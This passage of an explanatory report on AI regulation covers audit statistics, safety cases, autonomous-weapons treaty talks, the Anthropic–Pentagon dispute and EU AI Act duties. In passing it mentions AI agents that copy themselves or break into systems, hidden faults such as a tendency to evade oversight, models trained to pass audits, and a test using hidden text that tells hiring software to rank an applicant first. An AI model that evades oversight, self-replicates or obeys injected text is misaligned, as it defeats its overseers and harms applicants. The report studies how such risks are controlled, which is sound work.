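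The unstated premise is that a developer can't satisfy the regulator by any easier means than understanding the agent. Even for the same red line, whether this is true depends on the standard of proof. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that an agent copies itself in fewer than one task in 1,000, the developer can run 2,995 suitable tasks with no failures and doesn't need to learn how the agent works. If the limit is one in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion such tasks, and gaining some understanding of the agent starts to look easier.

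Developers might also comply by containing the system. Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, reports that Russell has asked how anyone can stop an AI from doing something without knowing how it does it, and answered "I don't know". Containment can enforce some red lines without that knowledge. For example, an agent can't copy itself to another computer if the one it runs on isn't connected to any others. But containment helps much less when a chatbot must not teach anyone to make a weapon, because the chatbot's answers have to reach the user.

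A strict standard of proof may also be impossible for any developer to meet, whatever it spends. The rule would then effectively ban the most capable systems. Russell would probably accept this, since he wants AI to face the same demands for proof as other high-stakes technologies. But companies would press the regulator to accept weaker evidence, and if it did, they would no longer need the understanding that the rule was meant to produce.

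### What a clean audit is worth

Again using invented figures, suppose a regulator asks for an audit of the models that developers submit, and 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault that could lead to a catastrophe. Like the earlier audit, which detected three in four hidden objectives, this one detects 75% of the faults, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models.

| | Audit finds nothing | Audit raises an alarm | Total |
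|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| No hidden fault | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A clean result cuts the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to about 2.8% (25/880), and an alarm raises it to 62.5% (75/120). The audit is clearly worth having, but a rule that required only a clean audit would let 25 faulty models through and block 45 sound ones unless their developers could appeal.

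The regulator must still use the chance of a fault to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance that a developer's AI systems cause a catastrophe during a set period of use. If every hidden fault would cause a catastrophe unless someone intervened, and the developer's controls stop 95% of these catastrophes, the remaining risk is 5% of the 2.8% chance of a fault, or 0.14%, which is slightly above that limit. A second clean audit, equally good and independent of the first, would lower the chance of a fault to about 0.8% and the risk of a catastrophe to about 0.04%.

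Each step in this calculation depends on an assumption that could be false. Two audits that use the same tools will tend to miss the same faults, in which case the second adds little. The controls may also fail most often on faulty models, especially if the fault is a tendency to evade oversight. And if developers learn to train models that pass the audit, its detection rate will drop. Someone has to write down these assumptions and defend them, which is the purpose of a *safety case*.

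### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice grew out of British industry, where inquiries or regulators turned to it after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil-platform fire of 1988. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) gives the example of an insulin pump whose developer claims it is "adequately safe for routine use". The developer first has to specify which pump, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means. The developer then splits the claim into smaller ones, such as that the risks of infection and dangerously low blood sugar have been dealt with adequately, and keeps splitting them until evidence can support each one directly.

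The airline's customer-service agent might need a case like this:

- *Claim:* The agent will not send a passenger's passport details to a stranger.
- *Argument:* The agent can send documents only through a separate program, which checks the recipient's address against the booking.
- *Evidence:* Engineers have reviewed that program, and hired attackers have failed to get around it.

A reviewer can see exactly how controllability contributes to a safe outcome here. The reviewer can also see that a thief who has already changed the address on the booking would still pass the check.

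Clymer and colleagues sort an AI developer's possible arguments into four types and illustrate them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Restrictions would stop the AI and its users even if they tried |
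| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service says it is | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe |

Controllability supports control arguments, while predictability and interpretability mostly support trustworthiness arguments. Inability arguments don't rely on any of the three. To make one, testers list ways someone could use the AI to cause a catastrophe, then design safer substitute tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapons instead of building one. They train the model on examples of these tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

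*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first safety cases to argue that the AI is unable to cause harm, because the other arguments lacked well-established methods. That argument is becoming harder to make for some hazards. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no developer of a comparable model could easily argue that it is unable to carry out a cyberattack. The other arguments are harder to support. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on how practical they were, how strong they could be, and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got top marks on all three. They expected that developers would probably need fundamental research advances to show that a capable AI isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.

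### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who had led the official review, describes piles of documents stating that the aircraft was safe when it obviously wasn't.

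The manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or inadequately addressed, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers who worked on the aircraft did not help write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

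Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method, because people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They look for evidence that it is safe and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't, she said in testimony reproduced in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says someone can always construct an argument that a system is safe, even if it is dangerous. She wants engineers to design safety in from the start. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she said a required process avoids the bias because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator.

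Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry listed the failed safety case as one of seven factors in the accident, alongside poor design since the 1960s, a history of fuel leaks and funding cuts. Leveson overstates this finding in her slides, where she says the inquiry placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended giving front-line staff a major role in writing them and renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

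Her comparison with required processes is also open to question. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the same mailing list, argues that assessors who read a developer's documents will be equally prone to bias under any form of certification. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* suggests that a technical standard contains its own generic safety case, because its drafters must have had reasons to think that the required evidence would show safety. They usually don't record those reasons, so it is hard to check whether they still hold for a new kind of system. This is a serious drawback for AI, where the systems change every few months.

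The worry about bias is harder to dismiss. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, call it credible in *Safety Cases* (2020). They also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases deliver benefits, but add that the same is true of most safety activities and that the real question is whether other approaches do better.

### Making someone argue the other side

The most direct remedy for confirmation bias is to assign someone to attack the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers search systematically for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might fail, and record how they answered each one. It also describes a *countercase*, an argument that the main claim is false. Hawkins proposes that developers look for challenges every time they split a claim into smaller ones, and that an independent review follow. For the airline's agent, one defeater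 is that the thief can change the address on the booking. The developer might answer it by programming the agent not to rely on any address less than a week old.

Clymer and colleagues go further and want outside experts to write a risk case, which the regulator would weigh against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is a fair point about the history, but it doesn't show that an opposing case would fail for AI. Outsiders with a motive to find faults seem especially useful when the developer knows far more about the product than the regulator does. They would also need access to the evidence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors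 examine the raw test results as well as a company's own safety case.

Feakins and colleagues make the stronger criticism that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines before release, but they can call them safe because they made careful decisions throughout development. Likewise, an AI developer should start the case before training, when it can still decide, for example, not to use a design that would make the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A case that starts after training can easily turn into what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". The criticism matters for real decisions because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

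### A safety case for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two regulations (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their driving systems do not pose an unreasonable risk. This is a duty about outcomes, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Russell recommends for AI in general.

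GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises what one of the two proposals asks of a manufacturer:

- run a safety management system
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- document a safety case showing that the system can safely do all of the driving
- monitor the vehicles in use and report what happens.

The safety case has to link simulations, track tests and experience on the road to the claim about risk. Simulations can cover rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van, but the manufacturer has to argue that the simulated child resembles a real one. Track tests can support that argument, and experience on the road can later contradict it.

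Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft did not prescribe a single numerical standard of performance. This makes sense because proving a low death rate before release would take so many miles of driving. But it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment, because a reviewer who doubts the safety case has no failed test to cite. Who reviews the case will depend on the country. European authorities approve vehicles before sale, whereas US carmakers certify their own, so American regulators might not review a safety case until the cars are already on the road.

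Autonomous Vehicle International calls the new standards "outcome-focused", which describes their goal well, though much of the daily work they require is procedural. The FIA, an international motoring federation, warns that the regulations begin an evolving framework and are not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

Driverless cars suit this approach better than general-purpose AI does. If a manufacturer's safety case predicts one injury crash per 2 million miles and the fleet has one every 500,000, the regulator will find out fairly quickly and can demand a better case or take the cars off the road. Regulators can't correct a chatbot's safety case this way if the risk is that the chatbot helps cause a pandemic, because they would have to wait for one to happen.

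## What did states choose in the talks on autonomous weapons?

In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It restricts weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and says compliance requires human judgement and control. Before agreeing, the states cut a call for such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The text is not binding, and in November the states postponed deciding whether to make the agreement they build from it binding.

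### The convention and the ban on indiscriminate attacks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Each kind of weapon has its own protocol, which states join separately. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states agreed in 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. In 2023 states told the group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so diplomats spent three years writing the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

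The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans indiscriminate attacks. The ban covers attacks that aren't aimed at a specific military target, and attacks with weapons that can't be aimed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. A crew breaks it by firing an accurate gun blindly into a town, or by firing a rocket that might land anywhere within five kilometres, however carefully they aim it. The ban on such rockets already works as a capability precondition, and the talks were partly about whether to add more.

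### The December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the draft that delegates took into the group's final year. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) These are its main clauses:

| Clause | What it says | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| III.1 | Never use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully | Capability precondition |
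| III.2 | Do not use a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances | Capability precondition |
| III.3 | Do not make civilians the object of an attack | Outcome duty |
| III.7.B | People responsible for the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately | Capability precondition, but only recommended |
| III.7.D | It should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism such as self-destruction | Capability precondition, but only recommended |
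| IV.1 | States should review whether the weapon's use would be legal | Procedural duty |

Clauses III.1 and III.2 look like bans on harm, but they depend on what the weapon and its crew are able to do.

Almost any drone would satisfy Clause III.1, because some lawful use is nearly always possible, such as attacking warships on the open sea. Clause III.2 is much harder to satisfy because it depends on the circumstances. A drone that attacks anything resembling a tank might satisfy it in an empty desert but not in a valley full of tractors.

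The word "anticipated" in III.2 is an addition, since Additional Protocol I covers only effects that cannot be limited. In the September debate, Israel wanted to delete it. It argued that IHL obliges commanders to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected damage, but does not make a weapon unlawful because its effects are hard to anticipate, and that surprises are normal in war. Austria replied that the clause fully reflected existing law. Israel is right about the protocol's wording, but Austria has the better argument on substance, because IHL forbids attacks whose *expected* harm to civilians is excessive, and a commander who can't tell what harm to expect can't apply that test. The clause also requires no more anticipation than IHL does, so an ordinary surprise would not breach it.

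Clause III.7 uses "should" throughout. Besides the two measures in the table, it recommends preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and confining it to a defined area and to military objects. The "and/or" in III.7.D considerably weakens the recommendation on deactivation. A drone that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself after 20 minutes, even if it had attacked a bus full of passengers after ten.

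The draft would also have barred states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. A state could have broken this rule just by making such a weapon, years before any war. In September, Türkiye objected that IHL governs the use of weapons and does not generally forbid making them, Russia thought the rule contradicted the duty to review new weapons, and South Korea wanted clearer exceptions. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the rule the next day and left the matter to future negotiations.

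### Why Pakistan wanted all four words

The December draft dropped the words predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which earlier drafts had used. Under that draft, people should instead understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects through testing and training. The chair's text for the last session, from 31 August to 4 September, restored all four words. Under paragraph 40(c), states should ensure that autonomous weapons select and attack targets predictably and reliably, and that the weapons' functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

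Delegates argued about this paragraph on 2 September. Their positions are paraphrased below because the record, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is an automatic transcript that the UN does not treat as official.

Pakistan called paragraph 40 the most important in its part of the text and gave each term in it a separate purpose. Other parts of the text called for people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can do that only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). The text also called for states to hold individuals accountable and investigate possible violations. Pakistan argued that neither is possible after an attack unless the weapon's designers have built in traceability and explainability.

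A commander who sends a drone to destroy tanks needs it to be predictable and reliable to judge before the launch whether the attack would be lawful. If the drone hits an ambulance, an investigator needs its behavior to be traceable and explainable to find out whether the commander chose the wrong area, an engineer trained the software badly or the enemy deceived the sensors. Otherwise, the commander and the engineer can each plausibly blame the other or the enemy.

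Pakistan argued convincingly about what commanders and investigators need, but didn't specify how much of each property is enough. Brazil argued similarly, deriving predictability and reliability from the duty to limit a weapon's effects, and the other two properties from accountability. Ireland argued that existing international humanitarian law is a minimum that states can go beyond, and that the words had to be included so that later negotiators could take them up.

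### Objections to the words

The United States objected to requiring states to understand a weapon in the abstract, saying that international humanitarian law contains no such norm. It offered to accept wording under which states test weapons, including for reliability, so that people can understand them and use them in line with the rules on attack. Under that wording, an army may do nothing wrong by fielding a drone it doesn't understand, as long as it doesn't attack with it.

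Russia said it did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It was willing to define the terms but would not accept them without definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but did not want these to become absolute requirements. It pointed out that nobody had agreed on technical or legal definitions of the terms.

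Other delegations distinguished between the four words:

| | Predictable | Reliable | Explainable | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Add "adequately" | Keep | Add "adequately" | Add "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Add "sufficiently" | Keep | Keep | Merge with "explainable" |
| India | Keep, with a qualifier | Keep, with a qualifier | Reservations | Reservations |
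| Israel | Add "sufficiently", and do not apply it to effects | Add "sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
| China | Delete | No objection | Delete | Delete |

China's reason was sovereignty. It wanted to avoid rules that would intrude too far into states' domestic affairs, and it asked that the rules allow for different national and military circumstances.

The complaint about definitions is partly justified, since "predictable" can mean several things and testers can measure only some of them well. But IHL already relies on terms that no treaty defines numerically. It requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and lawyers work out what those words mean from cases and military practice. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to keep working on the four terms than to leave them out of a text that is not yet a treaty.

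### What would "adequately predictable" mean?

The chair had removed the word "adequate" from the paragraph because delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye wanted it restored, arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a system that learns, or for any other complex system. Without a qualifier, it said, the paragraph seemed to require such a guarantee. France added that full explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also supported a qualifier in the afternoon session.

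Australia's version was the most useful because it tied predictability to a purpose. People should be able to predict and explain the weapon's behaviour well enough to judge whether its functioning and effects will comply with IHL. For the drone over the valley, the crew might need to be able to say before launch how likely it is to attack something other than a tank, and to support that estimate with tests in similar valleys rather than in a desert.

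The United Kingdom asked a similar question about explainability: who needs the explanation? It answered that the people who make decisions about developing and using the system do. It also noted that engineers call a system "traceable" when they can reconstruct how it produced an output, including the data behind it, not when they can find the commander responsible. Pakistan had presented traceability as a condition for holding individuals accountable. Reconstructing how the system produced an output would help with that, but it would not by itself show who was to blame.

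CCW states have avoided vague rules before by setting numerical limits. Under the convention's amended protocol on mines, agreed in 1996, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines still works after 120 days. A laboratory can test this capability precondition. By the calculation for clean trials, a manufacturer could support the stricter limit with 95% confidence if it tested 2,995 mines and all of them stopped working within 120 days.

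Ireland cited this protocol in September as proof that the CCW can set engineering requirements that go beyond general IHL. The protocol is a good precedent for a rule on deactivation, since a timer works in much the same way wherever the mine lies. It is a poorer precedent for predictability, because what an autonomous drone attacks depends on what it encounters, and the enemy will try to expose it to confusing situations.

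Türkiye and Canada objected to a paragraph saying that states "must ensure" individual accountability, because a court could read it as requiring states to achieve accountability every time, whatever steps they had taken. Canada proposed saying that states "take measures to ensure" it, which would change the obligation from one of result to one of conduct.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

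The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting international humanitarian law (IHL), wants stricter rules than paragraph 40(c) would have set. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for all others.

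The ICRC bases its case on how these weapons work. A soldier who fires a rifle chooses whom to shoot and when, but the user of an autonomous weapon launches it with a general target profile, and it strikes when its sensors find a match. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A user who also cannot foresee what will match the profile has no basis for judging whether the attack will spare civilians. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate in practice, and that an explicit ban would be clearer than leaving each army to reach that conclusion alone.

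Israel's point about surprises applies here too, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Artillery shells scatter, for example, but gunners know the pattern and can keep a village outside it. The ICRC's word "sufficiently" allows for that sort of uncertainty. The harder cases are weapons for which nobody knows the pattern, because the software has never operated in a particular town, in particular weather or against a particular enemy. The ICRC's ban would require an army to learn the pattern first or not use the weapon in those conditions.

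In September, the ICRC said the four properties connect a weapon's design to its user's legal duties. It also cited the mines protocol, which restates the general rules on attacks in one article and adds specific restrictions for mines in several others. The ICRC wanted the text on autonomous weapons to do the same, so it saw no need to choose between banning the harm and requiring the properties.

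### What survived in the adopted report

On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft that kept the disputed terms and explained them further. He also softened the start of the paragraph, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The earlier wording would have had states ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Under the new wording, which was close to what the United States had proposed, states would ensure only that these could be understood. Switzerland and Brazil warned against weakening the text further.

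The talks ran past their deadline on the evening of 4 September and finished in the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) contains none of the four words. It also omits references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier versions referred to international law more broadly. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria also complained about deletions and fundamental changes that a few delegations demanded at the last minute.

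At a meeting to prepare for the November conference, the chair summarised what remained in the report (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The report affirms that international humanitarian law applies and sets out related prohibitions. It requires control and human judgement, and lists measures for exercising them. Its measures on accountability and reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

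States kept two broad capability preconditions, human control and the possibility of understanding, and dropped the more specific ones. On the last day, Türkiye said that the text creates no new legal duties and that human control need not be constant or direct, according to the United Nations transcript. A state that shares this view could accept the report without changing any of its weapons.

Dropping "predictable" probably does less harm than dropping "traceable" and "explainable". A commander must still weigh the expected harm to civilians before attacking, so international humanitarian law (IHL) still indirectly requires some predictability. Investigators have no comparable rule. An army whose drone keeps no usable record of why it struck an ambulance may escape blame because nobody can reconstruct what happened.

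The report's definition of these weapons could make predictability harder to test. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the definition covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers intended. In a modern network, one unit's radar might find a vehicle, another unit's software classify it and a third unit's missile strike it. That combination may exist for only a few minutes, and it may not be possible to predict which combinations will form. An army could therefore test each part thoroughly without ever testing the combination it uses.

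Keeping the four words would not have created an outside inspector either. Under the December draft, each state would have reviewed its own weapons and could have chosen whether to share its methods with others. Russia considered it interference in domestic affairs even to require internal procedures for investigating incidents. Türkiye said that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. In civilian industries, a regulator can refuse to approve a product until the developer shows that it has the required property, but with autonomous weapons the developer, the user and the regulator would often be the same government.

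### The Pentagon's own requirements

The US opposed the four words, but its military still treats such properties as important. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy requires autonomous weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. They must complete attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. They must also be robust enough to minimise failures, and a system whose operating state changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again.

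These are capability preconditions, and in some ways they are more exact than paragraph 40(c). They cover predictability and controllability, and specify both the conditions and what the weapon must do when it cannot meet them. The United States could have offered this wording in Geneva to answer the complaint that nobody had defined the terms. But a government can revise its own policy at any time, and no other state can accuse it of breaking international law for not following it.

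### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The same issue arose in early 2026 in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. Anthropic supplied its Claude models on terms that ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on terms allowing any lawful use. It said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

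Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops do. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

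The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would have the company designated a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. On the night of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which barred the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

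The department wanted the law to be the only limit, which left the choice of means to the military. Anthropic wanted to bar this use of its models until they were reliable enough and people could oversee them properly. OpenAI's clause falls in between, and how much it forbids depends partly on the department's own policies. Current policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack.

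Amodei's argument fits the evidence on language models, which still make surprising mistakes and often can't predict them. But his statement included no test for a model to pass, so his condition was as open-ended as "adequately predictable". The department's policy would also have required a weapon built on Claude to function as anticipated. Both sides could therefore accept that reliability matters and still disagree about who decides when a model is reliable enough. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, but the department knows more about the conditions in which it would use them.

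### The November conference

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Midway through the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

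This majority was not enough under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the conference's last days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters made repeated concessions, and by about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the states dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

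The experts will keep drafting until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Because they also work by consensus, Russia or the United States could block that recommendation too.

The instrument's contents are just as undecided, and the agreed phrase does not require it to ban any weapon. The four words could return, because the September report left the result of future discussions open, but the states that opposed them will still take part in the talks. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

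Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to look outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the convention have done this before, negotiating separate treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could agree on much stricter terms because they did not need consensus, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

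## What do the EU AI Act and technical standards require?

The EU AI Act mostly requires properties and procedures and forbids few harms directly. Diplomats in Geneva could not agree to ask for "adequately" predictable weapons, but EU legislators enacted several similar requirements for civilian AI. Technical committees will decide much of what these requirements mean in practice, and their delays have helped push the main ones back to December 2027 and August 2028.

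### Four requirements for high-risk systems

The Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or watching for cheating in exams. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that need outside approval, such as lifts. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, rather than on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

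| Article | Requirement | Kind of rule | Words that set the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life until the remaining risk is acceptable | Procedural duty containing an outcome duty | "judged to be acceptable" |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | Capability precondition | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | Capability precondition | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
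| 15 | The system is accurate, robust and secure against attack | Capability precondition | "appropriate level" |

In practice the provider judges the risk first and an authority may disagree later, though Article 9 does not specify who judges. The article also leaves open how much a provider must spend. Suppose €500,000 of better training data would spare 100 applicants an unfair rejection. If Article 9 allows providers to weigh costs against benefits, the provider could decline to buy the data if preventing an unfair rejection is worth less than €5,000. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The final text requires them to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and lawyers disagree about whether that allows providers to consider cost. A provider that cites only cost seems to have a weak argument, because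 better data is technically feasible whatever it costs.

Article 13 concerns the system's output, so a provider can comply without knowing how its network works inside, which interpretability methods can reveal only to a limited extent. The article protects deployers. An affected person, such as a rejected applicant, has to rely on a separate right, in Article 86, to an explanation from the deployer. Ramachandram and colleagues therefore overstate Article 13 when they describe the Act as making systems interpretable by users and by the people affected.

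Under Article 14, overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar control. The article requires the provider to make oversight possible. It doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, even though people often defer to machines. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use but doesn't set a minimum.

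Words such as "appropriate" make each of these properties a matter of degree. For example, software that flags cheating in exams might wrongly accuse one honest pupil in 100, or about ten per exam in a school of 1,000 honest pupils. Whether that is an appropriate level of accuracy depends on the software's intended purpose and on the state of the art, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account. If competing products wrongly accuse only one in 1,000, the older product may become hard to defend even though it hasn't changed. This flexibility lets one law cover both exam software and medical devices, but the law doesn't specify the minimum levels a provider must meet.

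No article of the AI Act requires predictability by name. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act in July, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. The closest binding provision is Article 15, which requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life.

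### A ban that depends on safeguards

The Act prohibits some uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For providers, this ban depends on intent or safeguards as well as outcomes. It applies only if the provider intends the system to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

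The provider of a general-purpose image generator therefore breaks the ban by selling one that predictably makes such pictures without adequate safeguards. A single such picture does not necessarily mean the provider has broken it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. For these generators, the legislators have written something close to a capability precondition. This is a sensible compromise because no filter stops every attempt, but a regulator will have to decide how many failures to allow.

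The omnibus also relaxed a duty on staff training. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development but need not "guarantee any specific level", which plainly makes this an obligation of means in the French jurists' terms.

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must order the operator to remove that risk. Compliance is therefore no defence against a corrective order, although the order does not mean that the provider broke any requirement.

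### One recruitment tool's compliance file

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants from their CVs. Once the high-risk rules apply, its file would need roughly this evidence:

| Article | Evidence for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| 9 (risk management) | A list of hazards, such as ranking women or people with career gaps too low; test results against thresholds fixed beforehand; reasons for accepting the risk that remains |
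| 10 (data) | Where the training CVs came from, whom they under-represent, and how engineers checked them for bias |
| 11 and 12 (records) | A technical description of the system, and automatic logs of its operation |
| 13 (transparency) | Instructions that explain what a score means, how accurate it is for different groups and when not to rely on it |
| 14 (oversight) | A screen where recruiters can reject a ranking or halt the tool, and tests showing that they can use it |
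| 15 (accuracy, robustness, security) | Accuracy results, tests with reformatted CVs, and tests with hidden text that tells the software to rank an applicant first |
| 17 (quality management) | Procedures for design, testing, changes and complaints, with named people responsible |
| 72 (monitoring) | A plan for collecting and analysing data on how the tool performs in use |

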